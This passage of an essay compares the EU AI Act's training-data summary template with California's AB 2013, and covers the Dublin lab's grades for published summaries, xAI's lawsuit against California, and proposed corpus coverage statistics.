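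The first of the template's three parts gives general information, such as the model's name, the latest date of its data and the languages it covers. The provider ticks one of three boxes for the amount of text: under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. Olmo 3's main mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens falls in the middle box, as would a corpus a thousand times smaller.

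The middle part lists the sources, and the detail required depends on the kind of source. For text licensed from publishers, a provider only has to say that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or other media. The provider also has to say whether it trained on users' conversations, and name any model on the market that it used to generate synthetic training data. It has to name and link to a public dataset if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text. If a company trained on the six sources in Olmo 3's main mix as separate public datasets, it would have to name the web pages, the scientific PDFs and the code. It could describe the mathematical pages, the arXiv papers and Wikipedia in general terms, because each is below 3%.

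A company that crawls websites itself must identify its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped a million domains would therefore publish 100,000 names. These would probably account for most of the text, since big sites have far more pages than small ones, but the list would not show how much came from each. A parish history site with a dozen pages would almost certainly be among the 900,000 domains left out.

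The domain rule also does not apply to pages from Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. For a corpus like GPT-3's, which came mostly from Common Crawl, the list would cover less than a fifth of the text. Readers could look up the rest in Common Crawl's archive, but only if the company says which crawls it used.

The final part covers how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content. Quality filters and deduplication remove far more text, but the Commission chose to keep the details of companies' data curation confidential. It also does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources.

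The disclosure duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a company trained on a particular work.

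The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models also received questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

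### California's twelve topics

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. Four concern the data and its origin: the sources or owners, the number of data points, their types, and the period of collection. Four concern legal status: whether the datasets include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information, and whether they include aggregate consumer information. The last four concern use: how the data serves the system's purpose, when the developer first used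 it, how and why the developer cleaned or changed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each medium | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Websites | Top 10% of domains the company crawled itself | No separate requirement |
| Languages | A description, with a focus on official EU languages | Not among the twelve topics |
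| Filtering | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in the law itself |

California would probably enforce AB2013, its AI training data transparency law, through its general statute against unfair competition. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. As of January 2026, the state's attorney general had issued no guidance on this.

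### How Dublin researchers graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has graded the European summaries with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues designed. The method splits the template into 242 checks, such as whether the summary gives the provider's name. Each check scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, and important fields carry more weight. The transparency grade depends on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade depends on how easily people can find, read and understand the summary.

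The grades are a rough guide. The researchers chose the weights, and one of them scored each summary before another checked the result, which is less reliable than two people scoring separately. They also count optional fields as required, so a summary can follow the law and still lose marks. Their arithmetic is hard to follow in places. They say the overall score is the average of the section scores, but the eight transparency scores for Bielik, a Polish model, average 93% and its overall score is 88%. Above all, nobody outside a company can compare its summary with its secret training data, so a well-written false summary could earn a high grade.

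In January 2026 the researchers found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and had graded 64 of them.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
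| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

All six graded summaries from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small developers of open models. Some of these developers already publish their data, so they have little to lose by writing a detailed summary. The high grades show that a developer can complete the template properly, but a company with licensing deals and pending lawsuits may have more to lose by doing so.

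The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these gaps may be lawful, because one summary can cover several models with the same training content, and a model built on another needs a summary only of the added data. In other cases, a summary may exist that the researchers could not find. OpenAI, for instance, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the models' documentation.

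The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. When the lab published it in August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most companies said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so readers have no easy way to look up the unlisted websites. Mistral had not identified its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. Google covered a broad family of models with a single document.

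Some companies use wording that commits them to very little. Anthropic stated that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content. In its document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

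### What two summaries let a reader predict

A summary could get a good grade and still do little to help readers judge how far to trust a model's answers. One way to test this is to take a detailed summary and a vague one, and see whether a reader could use either to predict a political slant, a language the model handles poorly or a subject its training data barely covers. Bielik's summary and Microsoft's Phi-4 document are suitable because Blankvoort and colleagues describe both.

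SpeakLeash, the open project behind Bielik, used an optional field in its summary to explain that its data draws on Polish and EU legal and administrative text and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. A reader can expect good Polish and much weaker Silesian, since Wikipedia is a small source for any regional language. The summary also suggests that Bielik is stronger on Polish administrative law than a general model, but it does not show which subjects are scarce in the data. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether the data includes a hundred pages on the history of a Kashubian village or none.

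Bielik's published summary gives almost no basis for predicting the model's political slant. Statutes and official notices may give the model a formal tone, but they do not show which newspapers it learned from. SpeakLeash built Bielik by modifying a Mistral model and only has to describe the data it added. Most of what Bielik learned about politics probably came from Mistral's original corpus. If Mistral released the original model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

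The Phi-4 document gives readers too little information to judge whether the training data is slanted or where its coverage is thin. Its transparency score was 4% for public datasets, 0% for scraped data and 9% for synthetic and other data, so readers learn almost nothing about where the text came from. The document is most likely to disclose the languages, because they belong in the general section, which scored 71%. Even a full list of languages would not show how much text there was in each.

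A more thoroughly completed template would help only a little. A researcher could take the news outlets from a list of crawled domains and look up their political ratings in a database, but the list would not show how much text came from each outlet or how much remained after filtering. It would also miss official text copied to other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of their Chinese matches. For a thinly covered subject, the template provides only general descriptions such as "scientific text" or "press publications".

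### The developers' objections and the states' reply

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025. Its main argument concerns trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". If the state forces a company to reveal them, xAI argues, it takes the company's property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports the further claim that even a partial account of xAI's sources could show rivals what to collect.

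This argument is strongest for a precise recipe. The Olmo team trained many small models to find its mixture, and a competitor could copy it for free. Sokhansanj adds that the law covers models released before it existed, when their makers could reasonably have expected to keep their data secret. The argument is much weaker for the summaries that companies have published, because none of them would help a rival much. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, and xAI has posted one that names broad groups such as public internet data.

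xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that California wants to influence what Grok says by exposing the data behind it. The complaint points to a description of training data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Those words came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the bill itself or a legislator.

Copyright gives developers another reason not to name their sources, since naming a disputed one gives evidence to people who may sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, and Reddit has sued it for allegedly scraping users' comments. The AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training. The risk of being sued explains the vague summaries better than trade secrets do, but it is a poor argument against disclosure, since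 the European rule exists partly to help copyright holders find out whether they have a claim.

California replies that the summaries state facts about a product. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's attorney general called them "classic commercial speech", which the state may regulate more freely than other speech. The state says the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. It also says the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, summarises a brief supporting the law. The institute argues that the state has an interest in informing users and that the burden on xAI does not appear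 to be undue.

The European Commission addresses the trade-secret objection by requiring less detail in its template where it sees more risk to a business. It also recommends, but does not require, that companies tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular website.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the California law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. He accepted that some people might choose or avoid a model because of perceived political bias in its data, and wrote that they were entitled to do so. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes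 his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

The decision was a limited win for the state, because Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on free speech, but not that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. Until it does, developers have to publish their summaries. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, not whether the law is constitutional.

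A more general summary reveals less to rivals, but consumers also learn less from it, which makes California's position awkward. Bernal noted that the case might yet show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions, and the examples of Bielik and Phi-4 suggest that many of them are, at least for judging slant and coverage. xAI, which complains that the law requires too much disclosure, could therefore win partly because the law requires too little detail to be useful. Sokhansanj warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

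### Contents without reasons

Orr argues that more detail would not be enough, because a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why it is there, and people need the reasons to challenge a decision. Developers build datasets by trial and error, and one choice affects many later ones. The documentation is written afterwards and describes a tidy sequence of steps, so the choices seem to have had no alternatives. Orr calls the current summaries "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

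A list of sources for TildeOpen, the Latvian model, for example, would include Russian web pages, but it would not show that the developers had deleted whole subjects from them to keep out propaganda. A critic who saw only the list would not know to question that decision.

Current laws require companies to give some reasons for their data choices. California requires them to state the purpose of any data cleaning, and the EU template requires a general account of how they chose which part of a large public dataset to use. The published answers are vague, but a regulator could demand better ones without a new law.

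A company can give respectable reasons for almost any filter, and an outsider would find them even harder to check than a list of contents. Those reasons also matter more to some people than to others. A publisher, a regulator or a minority group that wants a developer to change its filter needs to know why the developer chose it, but a person asking a chatbot about a Welsh chapel organ would find it more useful to know how much text the corpus has on local history in Wales.

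### Coverage statistics

Neither law requires figures of this kind. The 2025 edition of the Transparency Index comes closer, giving companies credit for disclosing how their data divides among languages and domains. A fuller report could include the statistics in the table below. Researchers have already calculated most of them for open corpora, so the work is practical.

| Statistic | Example from open data | What it would help predict |
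|---|---|---|
| Share of text in each language | Arabic has 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages and 4.1% of the world's speakers | Weak languages |
| Share of each language's text from government-controlled outlets | About 4.7% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2, and none in Norwegian Nynorsk | Answers that favor a government |
| Ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text, by topic | 1.77 to 1 overall in Dolma 3 | Political slant |
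| Share of pages each filter removes, by region and subject | One language detector removed pages tied to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those tied to Northern Europe | Missing groups and places |
| Singleton rate for kinds of facts, such as dates of birth | No published figure for a commercial corpus | Subjects on which a model is likely to invent details |

State and public broadcasters supply nearly 8% of the pages in both Belarusian and Nynorsk, so a summary that said "web pages, including public media" would be equally true of both. Readers would need the figures in the table, which count only outlets under government control, to know to be careful with answers about the Belarusian government. Those figures are too low if official text has spread to other sites, so developers should also search for copied wording.

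A company could report each language's share in bands, such as 0.01–0.1% or 0.1–1%, instead of exact figures. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's main mix, the lower band would be 590 million to 5.9 billion tokens. Users would learn far more from these bands than from a list of languages, and rivals would learn little about how to build a better model. Shares for individual publishers reveal more about a company's training recipe and licensing deals, so the company could give those to the AI Office in confidence and publish only the totals for each type of outlet.

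Some of the statistics depend on judgments about which outlets a government controls and what counts as left-leaning. A company that chose its own definitions could make its corpus look more balanced than it is, so regulators would have to set common definitions, and an auditor with access to the corpus would have to check the results. Filtering and repetition also change the proportions, so the figures should describe the text as used in training, not as collected by the crawler.

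Statistics about a whole corpus cannot show whether a particular answer is right. If a report revealed a high singleton rate for local history, a user would still not know whether any page gave the date of the chapel organ, but would know to check dates like it. A company could also use the figures to make its chatbot show a warning under answers on thinly covered subjects and in weak languages. Unlike a standing notice, this warning would not appear under answers on well-covered subjects, such as the one about Darwin's book.
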